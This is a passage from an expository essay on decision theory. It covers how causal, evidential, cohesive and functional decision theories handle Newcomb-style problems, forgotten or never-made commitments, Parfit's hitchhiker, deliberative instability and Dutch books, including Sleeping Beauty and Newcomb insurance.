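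An evidentialist can answer that the agent doesn't know what kind of city she lives in. Suppose there are many cities of equal size, half with 80% one-boxers and half with 20%. Across all of them, one-boxers average $800,000 and two-boxers $201,000. Neal accepts a similar point about the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two people each do better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Cooperators may do better on average if players come from groups that differ in how often they cooperate and each plays against someone from her own group. He replies that people can't choose their group. The earlier dispute was also about whom to compare, but it grouped people by whether their box was full or empty instead of by city.

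Ahmed's defence of cooperation in that dilemma, which Neal quotes, also suggests a reply about groups. If two people deliberate in the same way, each learns where that leads only by deciding, so each possible decision is evidence of what the other will do. For an evidentialist, whether the other person is a simulation of her or just someone who reasons as she does affects only how strong the evidence is.

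Neal tries to make this kind of reasoning look less attractive with an election example. A conscientious voter supports the liberal candidate, but most conscientious people support the conservative. Her voting is evidence that other conscientious people will vote too, which is bad news for her candidate, so under EDT she should stay at home. Under CDT she should probably stay at home too, but only because one vote hardly ever matters, and she should vote if it takes little enough effort. An evidentialist could accept this result or appeal to the tickle defence.

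Functional decision theory's recommendation is less clear when the predictor bases its prediction on groups of people. Neal thinks the theory may recommend taking both boxes, because such a predictor has no model of the agent. The theory's followers would then usually find the opaque box empty, as followers of CDT do. The theory could still recommend taking only the opaque box if the agent thought the people in the predictor's records had used the same decision procedure as her, but Neal finds this far-fetched.

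Mira's Monday forecast could resemble either kind of prediction. If she asked herself what people like her usually do, she was predicting from a group. If she worked through the choice as though the boxes were in front of her, she came close to running Wednesday's deliberation in advance. But on both days she knew which day it was, so under CDT she should still take both boxes on Wednesday, however closely her thinking matched Monday's.

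## What if the agent has forgotten a plan, or never made one?

The main decision theories agree that someone who knows a Newcomb problem is coming, and can commit herself to one box before the prediction is made, should do so. Schwarz calls this uncontroversial. Even CDT supports it, because the commitment would cause the predictor to expect one box. Suppose Mira learns in January that a psychologist will examine her in February and that she will face the boxes in June. If he is right nine times in ten, under CDT she should pay up to $799,000 for a device that holds her to one box. An EDT agent would pay as much to keep the forecast of her choice sealed.

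Philosophers call this kind of commitment *binding*, and it can help even when nobody is predicting anything. In an example from Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one, faster and faster, so that he finishes within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, and each piece its share, but if she takes infinitely many pieces, God expels her from Eden, a loss of 10. Taking one more piece never turns a finite number of pieces into an infinite one, so if she regards her choices as independent, she should take every piece according to both CDT and EDT, and she ends up with −9. If she could bind herself to stop after a hundred pieces, she would get almost the whole apple and stay in Eden.

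Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that Eve lacks the useful ability to bind herself, and that decision theory is not at fault. Meacham (2010) disagrees in *Binding and Its Consequences*. He argues that an Eve who can bind herself has more options and so faces a different problem, and that her success in it does not excuse decision theory for giving bad advice to an Eve who can't.

### What forgetting does to a commitment

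By June, Mira may remember committing herself, may have forgotten it, or may never have heard of the game until she saw the boxes. How much this matters depends on what kind of commitment she made. Ferrero's *Three Ways of Spilling Ink Tomorrow* (2006) describes a lecturer who wants to make sure she spills some ink during tomorrow's lecture. She could take a pill that will make her arm jerk, hire someone to kill her if she doesn't spill it, or simply decide to spill it.

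Mira's version of the pill is a lock on the transparent box, which works whether or not she remembers fitting it. Her version of the hired killer is a contract that fines her $2,000 for taking both boxes. If she remembers the contract, even under CDT she should take only the opaque box, because the fine is larger than the extra $1,000. If she has forgotten it, she takes both and pays the fine. A psychologist who foresaw this would have left the opaque box empty, so she would finish $1,000 worse off than if she had never played.

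Simply deciding in advance to take one box doesn't help her under CDT, whether or not she remembers the decision, because taking both boxes in June still pays $1,000 more. Willpower doesn't help either, because, as Meacham points out, someone who always carries out her plans and always follows CDT can't plan to do something that CDT will forbid when the time comes. She needs an extra option, such as the lock. Schwarz adds that a person who has bound herself makes no decision in June and merely carries out her plan.

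An agent can also keep the record of a commitment but lose the commitment itself. Grünbaum, in *Memory and Commitment to Do*, observes that someone who stops assembling a wardrobe to have lunch usually goes back to it afterwards without deciding again. He contrasts her with the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new long-term memories and leaves himself notes. When he reads "Find him and kill him", he can't tell whether he still intends to do it, has already done it, or wrote the note for someone else. For Grünbaum, remembering a commitment means being committed again, which is different from believing that one once was. If in June Mira finds "one box" in her own handwriting, she has evidence of a plan but still has to make up her mind.

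### Parfit's hitchhiker

In the ordinary Newcomb problem, EDT recommends taking one box even if the agent has no plan. Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, distinguishes the theories better. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a woman is dying in the desert, and death would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. A driver will take her to the city if she promises to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the promise but can tell with 99% accuracy whether it is a lie.

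If she is someone who will pay, she has a 99% chance of losing $1,000 and a 1% chance of dying. If she is someone who won't, she has a 99% chance of dying:

- Paying: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990
- Refusing: 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

But once she is in the city, refusing saves her $1,000. Under CDT, she should refuse because paying can't affect a rescue that has already happened. She should also refuse under EDT, because she knows she is safe and paying is no longer evidence about whether she is rescued. If she can foresee this in the desert, she can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver probably leaves her there. The problem has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes.

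Two variations, invented here as illustrations, cover a forgotten plan and a plan never made. In one, she promised to pay, but heatstroke made her forget the promise. In the other, she was unconscious when the driver found her, and the driver judged from her character whether she would pay. In both, she knows how the driver decided by the time she is in the city.

| | Remembers resolving to pay | Resolved to pay, but forgot | Never made a plan |
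|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| EDT | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Resolute choice | Pay | Pay, if she can reconstruct the plan | No plan to keep |
| Cohesive and functional decision theory | Pay | Pay | Pay |

Resolute choice is Edward McClennen's proposal that a rational agent adopts the best plan available and then keeps to it, even when she would choose differently if starting afresh. The woman who was unconscious has no plan to keep to, but the hitchhiker with heatstroke can probably reconstruct hers, because her rescue is evidence of it. If she would otherwise consider an honest promise and a lie equally likely, her survival makes it 99% likely that her promise was honest.

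In David Gauthier's theory of constrained maximisation, a disposition is rational if someone who has it can expect to do at least as well as they would with any other. Gauthier used this idea to argue for cooperating with people who are likely to cooperate in return. Meacham groups Gauthier's theory with McClennen's as requiring an earlier commitment. But a disposition, like a habit, can outlast the memory of acquiring it, so forgetting is less of a problem for a constrained maximiser than for a resolute chooser.

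### Doing your part in a plan you never made

Meacham's own proposal, *cohesive decision theory*, needs no earlier commitment. It tells the agent to do now what she would have bound herself to do if she had been able to. Since she may not know what she believed at the start, one version has her estimate it. The value of a strategy S is then

Σᵢ Pr(cᵢ) × Σⱼ cᵢ(wⱼ : S) × u(wⱼ)

Here each cᵢ is a set of credences she may have started with, and Pr(cᵢ) is how likely she now thinks it is that she did. Each wⱼ is a way the world might be, u(wⱼ) is its value to her now, and cᵢ(wⱼ : S) is how probable it is, by those initial credences, if she follows S. There are causal and evidential versions, which differ over how to read that last "if". In practice she would:

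1. List the initial credences she may have had, and weight each by its present probability.
2. Take each complete strategy, which assigns an act to every combination of beliefs, values and options she could have, and work out its expected value by each set of initial credences.
3. Average those values, using the weights, and find the strategy with the highest average.
4. Look up what that strategy prescribes for someone with her present beliefs and options, and do it.

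What she has learnt since the start matters only in the last step, where it helps determine which part of the strategy applies to her. It doesn't affect which strategy is best.

The thought experiment *counterfactual mugging* shows how much difference this makes. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks Mira for $100. If it lands heads, he gives her $10,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid after tails. The coin has landed tails. Under CDT and EDT, she should keep her money, since paying would bring her nothing. By her initial credences, a strategy of paying was worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, and a strategy of refusing was worth nothing. She should therefore pay under the evidential version of cohesive decision theory, and also under the causal version if the prediction came after the point from which she evaluates strategies.

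*Counterfactual Mugging*, the post that introduced the problem, stresses that she could not have committed in advance, because she first heard of the game after the coin had landed. It also rules out later rounds, so she can't hope to benefit from a reputation for paying.

Suppose Mira can't remember what she originally believed about the coin. She may have thought it was fair, or that heads had only a 1 in 1,000 chance. Paying is the better strategy as long as the average initial probability of heads is above 1 in 101, so she should pay if there is at least a 1.8% chance that she thought the coin was fair. Because the stakes are so unequal, she needs only a very rough idea of her initial credences.

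Roughly knowing the reasons for a forgotten plan doesn't help the agent when several plans were equally good. Suppose that in January Mira chose whether to take an opaque red box or an opaque blue box in June, and the assistant put $1,000,000 in the box she chose. Her reasons didn't favour either colour, so going over them again gives her only an even chance of picking the right box. Remembering the plan would raise her expected winnings by $500,000.

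Eve has a similar difficulty. Stopping after a hundred pieces is about as good as stopping after a thousand, and every piece is part of some excellent plan. If she looks for a new acceptable plan at each piece, she may take them all. Meacham notes that his theory permits Eve to stop, whereas resolute choice would require her to stop if she had planned to.

### How functional decision theory gets there

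Functional decision theory also implies that the hitchhiker should pay. Under this theory, she evaluates each act by what she could expect if her decision procedure output that act when given her observations as input. The evaluation doesn't depend on what she believed at the start of her life.

In the city, the hitchhiker's input is "I have been rescued". An EDT or CDT agent takes the rescue as given and compares losing $1,000 with losing nothing. A functional decision theorist uses the rescue only to identify which output she is choosing. The driver's judgement depended on her decision procedure, so if that procedure output "refuse" on this input, the driver would probably have left her in the desert. She compares an expected −$10,990 for paying with −$990,000 for refusing, and pays.

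Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation *subjunctive dependence* and distinguish it from mere correlation. If their two calculators both happened to be pink, we would learn nothing about one by repainting the other.

They use binding to show why this matters. A follower of CDT would gladly bind herself to take one box before the predictor acts, because that would fill the box. In the smoking case, where a lesion causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes, she would refuse to bind herself not to smoke, even before the cancer spread, because not smoking would do nothing for her health. Functional decision theory recommends taking one box and smoking, which matches both choices, and its followers don't need to bind themselves first.

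The evidential version of cohesive decision theory distinguishes the two cases less clearly. If a lesion influences which strategy people follow, a strategy of smoking is evidence of the lesion, even under the agent's initial credences. Neal thinks functional decision theory should recommend smoking here too, because other people's decisions have no bearing on whether the agent has the lesion.

But functional decision theory is harder to apply. A procedure that outputs "pay" on a certain input does so as a matter of logic, so supposing that it outputs "refuse" is like supposing that a sum has a different answer. Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for working out what else would be different if it did, and they describe finding one as perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. The hitchhiker's case is easy only because we are told that the driver's judgement depends on the hitchhiker's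 decision.

### Why should an old plan count now?

Ferrero uses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has sincerely resolved to quit. When he next sees the tables, he realises that nothing prevents him from playing, because his resolution is now only a memory. He isn't weak-willed. If he could bind himself by deciding, it seems he can also release himself by deciding.

Ferrero answers that a decision normally holds because the reasons for it still hold. A person who remembers thinking the matter through is entitled to act without going over it again, as long as nothing relevant has changed. On this view, someone who forgets an ordinary plan loses only some time, because she can repeat the reasoning and reach the same conclusion.

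In these problems, however, the reasons may change between the plan and the act. Under CDT, Mira's reason to commit herself to taking one box lasts only until the psychologist makes his prediction in February. Under EDT, her reason for taking one box lasts until she learns what he predicted. The hitchhiker's reason disappears under both theories when she reaches the city. So a resolute chooser has to explain why she should keep a plan when her original reasons for it no longer hold.

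Hoefer, Viger and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, argue that a rational person's states of mind cohere over time. They compare a decision to a golf swing, which must continue after the ball is hit. This coherence links the agent's choice to the prediction through a common cause, and they conclude that the usual argument for two-boxing is mistaken. But a causal decision theorist can accept the common cause and still take both boxes, since the choice doesn't change what is in them.

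Cohesive decision theory avoids the gambler's difficulty because it does not treat past resolutions as binding. The agent applies the rule now, even if she never made the plan it refers to. A critic can still ask why it is reasonable for her to care what looked best by her initial credences. Meacham replies that if "reasonable" means maximising expected value by her current credences, the critic has assumed the theory they are defending. He says the real test is whether the rule gives intuitively correct advice.

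Meacham describes an alcoholic who enjoys her local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes there. His theory tells her to go even though she will probably drink, because the best strategy is to go and stay sober.

The theory also tells people to accept a worse result when they know exactly what each act will bring, as the hitchhiker does in the city. Carlsmith (2021), in *Can you control the past?*, doesn't think this objection is decisive. One reader suggested to him that someone who has truly committed herself doesn't choose the worse result, because she no longer has a choice. Carlsmith replied that this defence works if commitments literally remove options, at least where the person has made one. The hitchhiker who was unconscious has made no commitment, so she needs a different defence.

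### Which starting point?

Carlsmith suspects that an attractive form of EDT would have the agent follow the policy she would have wanted to commit to from a position where she had "forgotten" some of what she now knows. But he finds it extremely unclear which position she should use and which policy she would prefer from there. The agent deliberately imagines having forgotten these things, and she has to decide how much to forget.

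Meacham considers using the agent's first credences, but thinks it would be arbitrary to prefer them to her later ones. He prefers "ur-priors", the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence. The two can lead to different choices. If an agent came into existence already certain of what was in the opaque box, her first credences would favour taking both boxes. Her ur-priors would not include that certainty, so by the evidential version she should take one. An advantage of ur-priors is that the agent doesn't need to remember them. But philosophers disagree about whether there is one correct set for everyone.

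In Schwarz's example *Newcomb's Revenge*, the boxes look the same as before, but a demon has put the million in the opaque one only if he thinks the agent would take both boxes in the original Newcomb problem. Everyone does best to take both boxes here. If they do, and the demon is always right, people who would two-box in the original problem leave with $1,001,000, and people who would one-box in it leave with $1,000.

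If the original predictor is also always right, a disposition to one-box gains $999,000 in Newcomb's problem and loses $1,000,000 in the Revenge, so the disposition is worth having only if the original problem is at least slightly more likely than the Revenge. Schwarz sees no reason to think it is. One of his readers replied that people often judge others' character to decide whether to trust them, while demons who punish trustworthiness are rare. Schwarz answered that decent behaviour in those everyday cases may have simpler explanations, since people also care about each other and about their own integrity.

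Yudkowsky and Soares consider a problem unfair if it rewards agents for how they decide rather than for what they are predicted to do. It's debatable whether the Revenge is unfair, because the demon does respond to a predicted act, though in a different problem. Even if it were unfair, a cohesive decision theorist could not ignore it, because she is choosing a strategy for every situation she might face and has to weight each one, fair or unfair, by its probability.

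### Possibilities the agent had not thought of

An agent may also have made her plan, or set her initial credences, without thinking of something important. Macé, Clifton and Kollin discuss this in *Open-minded updatelessness* because they worry that early AI systems might rush into commitments they would later recognise as mistakes. In their terms, a *closed-minded* agent keeps her plan when she later thinks of the new possibility. An *open-minded* agent asks what credences she should have had at the start if she had thought of it, then follows the plan those credences favour, as far as her past acts still allow.

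Their example is a game of Chicken, in which Alice and another driver head towards each other and each can swerve or keep going. The other driver predicts Alice's policy perfectly and commits first, and she sees what he does before she chooses. If he swerves and she keeps going, she gets 0. If he keeps going, she gets −1 by swerving and −10 by crashing. Alice plans never to swerve, because a driver who foresees this will swerve himself.

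Then he keeps going, and she realises for the first time that some drivers might never swerve, whatever they predict. If p is the probability she should have given to such a driver at the start, the two policies are worth:

- Never swerving: −10p
- Swerving if he keeps going: −1

An open-minded Alice swerves if p is above 0.1. If p should have been 0.2, keeping her old plan would be worth −2, twice as bad as swerving.

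She doesn't simply update on what she has just seen. Suppose p should have been 0.05. Never swerving was then the better policy, at −0.5, so she keeps going. But a normal driver would have foreseen that policy and swerved, so she can work out that this driver won't, and she drives into a crash she could have avoided. The same willingness to take a known loss makes the hitchhiker pay, but it is much harder to accept here.

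An ordinary driver can also exploit Alice's open-mindedness. If p should have been 0.2, he can keep going to make her think of drivers who never swerve, and she will then swerve for him. Macé and colleagues accept this drawback because avoiding it would mean following a plan that she now thinks was bad from the start. They leave open how she should set her revised credences, and so which starting point is right.

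### When a CDT agent rewrites itself

A computer program that follows CDT might try to avoid these difficulties by changing its own code. Suppose it rewrites itself on 1 March, knowing that it may face Newcomb problems later. Predictors who examine it in April will see the new code, so a rule to take one box will cause them to fill the box. At 90% accuracy, this rule is worth $799,000 more than a rule to take both, so the program should adopt it by CDT's own standard.

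If a predictor examined the program in February and will present the boxes in June, CDT instead recommends taking both boxes. Nothing the program does in March can affect a prediction made in February, so a rule to take one box would only cost it $1,000. The program therefore writes code that takes one box if the prediction was made after 1 March and both if it was made before. It does so even if the February predictor foresaw every line of the new code. One of Carlsmith's readers pointed out that this is why self-modification can't repair CDT. Meacham similarly points out that someone who follows CDT and can bind herself will still take both boxes if the predictor acted before she was born.

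Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a theory can be the right account of rational choice if it recommends that its followers stop using it for future problems as soon as they can. Some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, accept this consequence. They can say that CDT is consistent, since it recommends giving something up to influence a prediction only when the agent can influence it.

The new code works as intended only if the program will know in June when the prediction was made. Suppose it expects to lose its records of dates, so that it has to write one rule for every case. If r is the probability that the prediction comes after the rewrite, a rule to take one box gains

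r × $799,000 − (1 − r) × $1,000

which is positive whenever r is above 1 in 800. CDT then recommends one box for all the undated problems, including any with a prediction from February. A February predictor who foresaw the lost records would probably have filled the box, and the program would collect a million dollars that it would have missed if it had kept track of the date.

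## Does missing memory make a decision policy unstable or exploitable?

The self-rewriting program benefited from losing its records of dates, because it then had to write one rule to cover every case. But memory loss might also leave an agent unable to settle on any choice, or willing to accept bets that together are certain to lose money.

### When deciding gives a reason to change one's mind

A decision problem is *unstable* for an agent if, whichever act she decides on, her decision gives her a reason to prefer another. Pruss's committed one-boxer had a reason to switch to taking both boxes, but no reason to switch back afterward. In Death in Damascus, the agent has a reason to switch whichever city she decides on.

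Suppose again that Death is coming for Tereza in whichever city he has predicted she will be in, but that fleeing to Aleppo now costs her nothing. Surviving is worth 10 and dying is worth 0. Death is practically never wrong. Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, starts the agent off 60% confident that Death will be in Damascus. Under CDT, staying there is then worth 4 and fleeing is worth 6, so Tereza leans towards Aleppo. But the more likely she thinks she is to go to Aleppo, the more likely it is that Death will be there. The value of each option is

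10 × (1 − the probability that she chooses it)

so whichever city she decides on looks like the wrong one.

Decision theorists call an act *ratifiable* if it still looks best to an agent who has decided on it and treats that decision as evidence. Under CDT, neither of Tereza's options is ratifiable, but taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is. As Tereza's example suggests, the values CDT assigns to options often depend on what the agent expects to do. James Joyce has stressed that Newcomb's problem is unusual because the ranking of its two options never changes.

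In 1990, Skyrms proposed a way to resolve unstable cases, using a model of deliberation like the one he had applied to the tickle defence. The agent leans towards options that are worth more than her present state of indecision, which is worth the average value of her options, weighted by how likely she is to choose each. Tereza's indecision is worth 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 6 = 4.8 at the start. Fleeing is worth more, so she moves towards it until she is 50% likely to do either. Both options are then worth 5, so she has no reason to lean further and has reached a *deliberative equilibrium*.

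Philosophers disagree about what she should do when she reaches equilibrium. Arntzenius thinks the equilibrium itself is the rational outcome, so she should in effect randomise. Joyce says she may pick either city, since neither looks better than the other.

### Forgetting which way one was leaning

Tereza doesn't need to remember her earlier leanings. If someone interrupts her and she has to start again from 10% or 90%, she still ends up at 50%.

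Other decisions reinforce themselves. In another of Fusco's examples, a very good predictor leaves $10 in Hoboken if she expects a resident to stay there, and $15 in Secaucus if she expects him to take the free bus there. If the resident thinks he is 25% likely to go, he expects $7.50 from staying and $3.75 from going. Skyrms's rule then makes him certain to stay, and he collects $10. If he had started out thinking he was more than 40% likely to go, he would have ended up in Secaucus with $15.

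Suppose he leans towards Hoboken only because he has collected money there every month for years, and he now forgets this. He starts again from 50% and takes the bus. If the predictor foresaw his amnesia, he is $5 better off because of it. If she did not foresee it, the money is in Hoboken and he gets nothing.

Not every theory makes his choice depend on his starting point. EDT recommends the bus whatever he first expected, because going is worth $15 and staying $10. Fusco prefers a version of CDT that permits him to take the bus even if it looks worse at first, since it will look better once he is nearly there. Arntzenius thinks an agent with several equilibria should choose the one with the highest expected value, which also leads to Secaucus.

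*Absentmindedness and persistent instability* finds that forgetting can make an absent-minded driver's problem unstable even when nobody is predicting anything, and that tossing a coin may not help. Suppose getting home by the second exit is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0. If the driver can't randomise, she again has no stable policy under CDT. A fair coin would get her home one time in four. But if she follows CDT, counts journeys and expects to toss the coin at each exit, driving straight on looks better than exiting, at 0.375 against 0.25. No other bias of the coin is stable either.

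The driver's forgetting creates the instability, but it persists only because of an odd belief about the coin. Counting journeys rather than visits to exits, she thinks it 50% likely that the first toss sends her off the road, 25% likely that it keeps her on and she is still at the first exit, and 25% likely that she is now at the second. So, supposing she is at the first exit, she believes that a fair coin she has not yet tossed has only a one-in-three chance of keeping her on the road. If she gave it the usual one-in-two chance, continuing about 59% of the time would be a stable policy. If she counted visits, tossing the fair coin would itself be stable.

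### Not knowing whether the prediction has been made

Bostrom (2001), in *The Meta-Newcomb Problem*, makes the agent uncertain about the order of events. Suppose Mira faces the usual two boxes. The predictor may already have filled the opaque box according to his prediction, as in the standard problem. Or he may be waiting to see what she does, in which case he will put in the million only if she takes one box. He acts first about half the time. A second predictor, the Metapredictor, has an excellent record of foreseeing both of them, and he tells her that one of two things is true:

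- She will take both boxes, and the predictor will act after her.
- She will take only the opaque box, and the predictor has already acted.

An evidentialist takes one box and leaves with a million dollars. Under CDT, Mira's reasoning goes round in a circle:

1. She expects to take both boxes, so the predictor must be waiting to see what she does.
2. Her choice will therefore determine what he puts in the box, and she should take only one.
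3. If she takes only one, he has already acted.
4. Her choice then makes no difference to the contents, so she should take both.

Bostrom leaves her there, but the loop has a resting point of the kind that Skyrms described. If the predictor is waiting, taking one box gains her $999,000. If he has already acted, it costs her $1,000. Let p be the probability that she takes both boxes, which is also the probability that he is waiting. Taking one box is better when

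p × $999,000 > (1 − p) × $1,000

or when p is above 1 in 1,000. Her equilibrium is therefore to be 99.9% sure that she will take one box.

Mira is caught in a loop because the Metapredictor has linked the timing of the predictor's move to her choice, not because she doesn't know the order. If she forgot what the Metapredictor had said, she would think it equally likely that the predictor had already acted and that he was waiting. Taking one box would then be better by $499,000 on average, and deciding to take it would not change her mind about the order, so a follower of CDT could take one box and get the million. The program that lost its records of dates also avoided a loop, because the rule it chose was no evidence of when the prediction had been made.

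### Selling Tereza a worthless ticket

An agent who settles at an equilibrium may still lose money there. Suppose Death can foresee everything Tereza does, including the result of any coin she tosses. As she chooses a city, someone offers her a ticket that costs $1 and pays $10 if she survives. She has four buttons, one for each city with the ticket and one for each city without it.

At her equilibrium, she thinks Death is equally likely to be in Damascus or Aleppo. Under CDT, these probabilities don't depend on which button she presses, so either city gives her an even chance of survival and the ticket is worth $5. She buys it for $1. But once she has pressed the button, she knows that Death is waiting wherever she is going, so she sells the ticket back for a cent. An observer could have predicted that she would lose 99 cents.

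Philosophers call this kind of scheme a *money pump*. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one, although together they are certain to lose her money. An EDT agent would refuse the ticket, because she is almost certain to die given either choice of city.

The ticket's value doesn't depend on whether Tereza remembers what she chose. Even if she forgot which button she had pressed, she would still know that Death was in the same city. The value depends on Death's ability to foresee the coin toss. If he couldn't foresee it, she would survive half the time, and the ticket would earn her $4 on average.

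*Dutch-Booking CDT* generalises the method. The bookmaker looks for an act whose value under CDT differs from its value given that the agent performs it. The bookmaker then sells the agent one bet together with the act and another afterwards. A reader of *When is CDT Dutch-Bookable?* makes the practical objection that such a scheme needs a mind-reader, and followers of CDT have good reason not to let anyone read their minds.

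Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a simpler sale. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The seller has put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not take. She predicted that he would take at most one, so at least one box contains $3. The buyer must therefore think at least one of the boxes is 50% or more likely to contain the money. That box is worth at least $1.50 to him on average, so CDT recommends buying it. But if the seller's predictions are right 75% of the time, whichever box he buys is empty 75% of the time, and he loses 25 cents on average.

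Schwarz's *More troublesome sequential choices* also discusses the second version, in which the buyer can pay 20 cents in advance to avoid being offered the boxes. He pays if he foresees that he will buy one and expects to lose 25 cents. He could have kept his 20 cents by refusing both to pay and to buy a box.

The buyer could beat the seller by tossing a coin whose outcome she can't predict, since the box he picks would then be full at least half the time. But the seller might leave both boxes empty whenever she foresees that he will toss a coin. Neal suspects that cases like this may be impossible to set up in practice, because a buyer who keeps changing his mind is already choosing more or less at random. Neal has worked out this argument only for Newcomb insurance, a problem described below.

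### Can forgetting alone cost an agent money?

Tereza and the buyer remember everything, and they lose because someone has predicted them. Could a follower of CDT lose money as foreseeably without a predictor, just because they forget?

CDT can recommend a sure loss even without an explicit predictor. In Ahmed's *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Billy offers Suzie a choice of two bets on a proposition P. The first wins $10 if P is true and loses $1 if it is false. The second wins $1 if P is true and loses $10 if it is false. The first bet is better by $9 either way. But P concerns the causes of Suzie's choice, and it is true exactly when she takes the second bet. CDT therefore recommends a bet she is certain to lose over one she is certain to win. Suzie has no missing memory in this example, and one could say that it contains an implicit predictor. Fusco, discussing similar bets, treats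 the laws of nature as a predictor.

The Sleeping Beauty problem provides an example that depends on forgetting. Beauty wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. On Sunday, before she sleeps, a bookmaker offers her a bet that wins $16 on tails and loses $14 on heads, which is a good bet if heads and tails are equally likely. Each time she wakes, he offers another bet that wins $11 on heads and loses $10 on tails.

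| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | −$14 | +$16 |
| Bets on waking | +$11 | −$10, twice |
| Total | −$3 | −$4 |

Suppose she follows CDT and still gives heads a probability of 1/2 when she wakes. Her choice at one waking can't affect what she does at another, so the second bet looks worth 50 cents, and she accepts it every time. She loses money whichever way the coin lands. If she could remember Monday, she would know on Tuesday that the coin had landed tails, refuse the last bet and finish $6 ahead on tails.

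Christopher Hitchcock published a Dutch book against this combination in 2004. In 2010 Rachael Briggs published one against followers of EDT who give heads a probability of 1/3. Neither combination is the right one for the absent-minded driver. Agents with the other two combinations, CDT with 1/3 and EDT with 1/2, refuse the waking bet in the table, which they value at −$3 and −$4.50 respectively.

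Conitzer (2017), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, constructs a set of bets that guarantees a loss for followers of evidential decision theory (EDT), whichever probability they give to heads. In his variant, Beauty wakes in rooms of different colours, so she can tell some wakings apart. The argument works only if betting in one room is evidence that she would also bet in a room that looks different. An evidentialist who denies this can avoid the loss, but it is hard to see why her choice would be strong evidence about what she does in identical rooms and no evidence about what she does in a room of another colour.

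In *A dutch book for CDT thirders*, Korzukhin (2020) constructs a Dutch book against followers of CDT who give heads a probability of 1/3. He argues that this and Hitchcock's Dutch book together amount to one against CDT itself. He thinks the problem is that CDT lets an agent's decision depend on the value of outcomes she knows cannot happen.

A variation on Mira's two-day game shows how this can cost her money even when no one has predicted anything. As before, she chooses A or B on each day without knowing which day it is, but every payoff is now $10 lower. She pays nothing if she chooses A twice, $5 if she chooses B twice, and $10 if her choices differ. If she is sure that she always chooses B, CDT again gives her no reason to switch, since choosing A just this once would cost her $10 instead of $5. She pays an avoidable $5 because she takes account of a mismatch that she is certain will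 never occur.

With a working memory she would pay nothing. She would choose A on the first day, knowing that on the second she would remember it and choose A again. So forgetting alone can leave a follower of CDT with a sure loss. She could still avoid the loss, because the result that Tewolde and colleagues restated guarantees that always choosing A is stable too, but she may settle on a worse policy. This can't happen when the payoffs from separate occasions add up, as Beauty's do, because a follower of CDT who counts visits then always maximises her average winnings.

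Defenders of CDT may accept that Mira loses but deny that she is irrational. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* considers two followers of CDT whom a bookmaker can exploit as a pair. If one of them had refused to open her box while her partner behaved as expected, she would have faced an expected loss of $15, so opening it was sensible. On this view, a Dutch book is supposed to reveal an inconsistency in how someone values things, and this one doesn't. Mira on her two days is much like such a pair. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, more generally rejects using money pumps to draw conclusions about rational belief and preference from how rational agents behave over time. These replies have some force, but they are weaker for Mira than for two strangers because she bears both losses herself.

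### Newcomb insurance

Ahmed's Newcomb insurance problem asks the agent to bet on the predictor after she has chosen her boxes. The transparent box is empty. The opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected her to take it alone, and nothing otherwise. Before she opens it, she has to bet on whether the prediction was right. If she bets that it was right, she wins $25 or loses $75. If she bets that it was wrong, she wins $75 or loses $25. Her totals are:

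| Plan | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take one, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Take both, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Take both, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

If the predictor's accuracy is R, betting "right" is worth 100R − 75 dollars on average, so both CDT and EDT recommend it when R is above 0.75. But each plan that ends with this bet pays $50 less in both columns than the plan with the opposite box choice and the opposite bet. For example, taking one box and betting "right" pays $50 less than taking both and betting "wrong".

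Two-boxers often tell one-boxers that they could have done better by taking both boxes, whatever was in the opaque one. Ahmed argues that the same complaint applies to anyone who follows CDT through the two stages. It also applies to EDT, so he thinks it can't count in favour of either theory.

Schwarz replies in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* that the complaint makes sense only for a single choice. Someone who is choosing her boxes can't also make her later bet, so she should treat that bet like another person's act. Two prisoners who betray each other would both have done better by cooperating, but that doesn't show either made a mistake given what was in his power.

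Schwarz admits that a puzzle remains. Nothing relevant seems to change between the two stages, yet if the agent made both choices at once, under CDT she could never settle on taking one box and betting "right". Once she was confident of that plan, taking both boxes and betting "wrong" would look $50 better. Schwarz answers that the two plans differ at both stages, so she could switch between them only if she controlled both choices at once.

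When she chooses stage by stage, her decision about the boxes reinforces itself. She knows that she will bet "right", so taking one box is better if she thinks the predictor more than 50% likely to have expected that, and taking both is better if she thinks it less likely. Deciding on either option makes her more confident that he expected it. As with the resident of Hoboken, the outcome depends on where she began, and she ends up with about $125 or about $25. Schwarz favours a version of CDT that picks the better of these equilibria, so a forgotten leaning would not matter.

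Neal doubts that the problem could arise by ordinary means. He imagines a participant choosing between the two plans that no other plan beats in both columns: taking one box and betting "wrong", or taking both boxes and betting "wrong". The one-box plan is worth $75 for certain. If the predictor is right 80% of the time, the two-box plan looks worth $135 when she is sure she will take one box, but only $15 when she is sure she will take both. So she keeps changing her mind. In Neal's version, a display shows her current choice, a button changes it, and the choice becomes final when a hidden timer reaches zero. A bell rings when ten minutes remain, but she can't judge to within a few seconds when the time will run out. She ends up pressing the button repeatedly, spending half her time on each choice.

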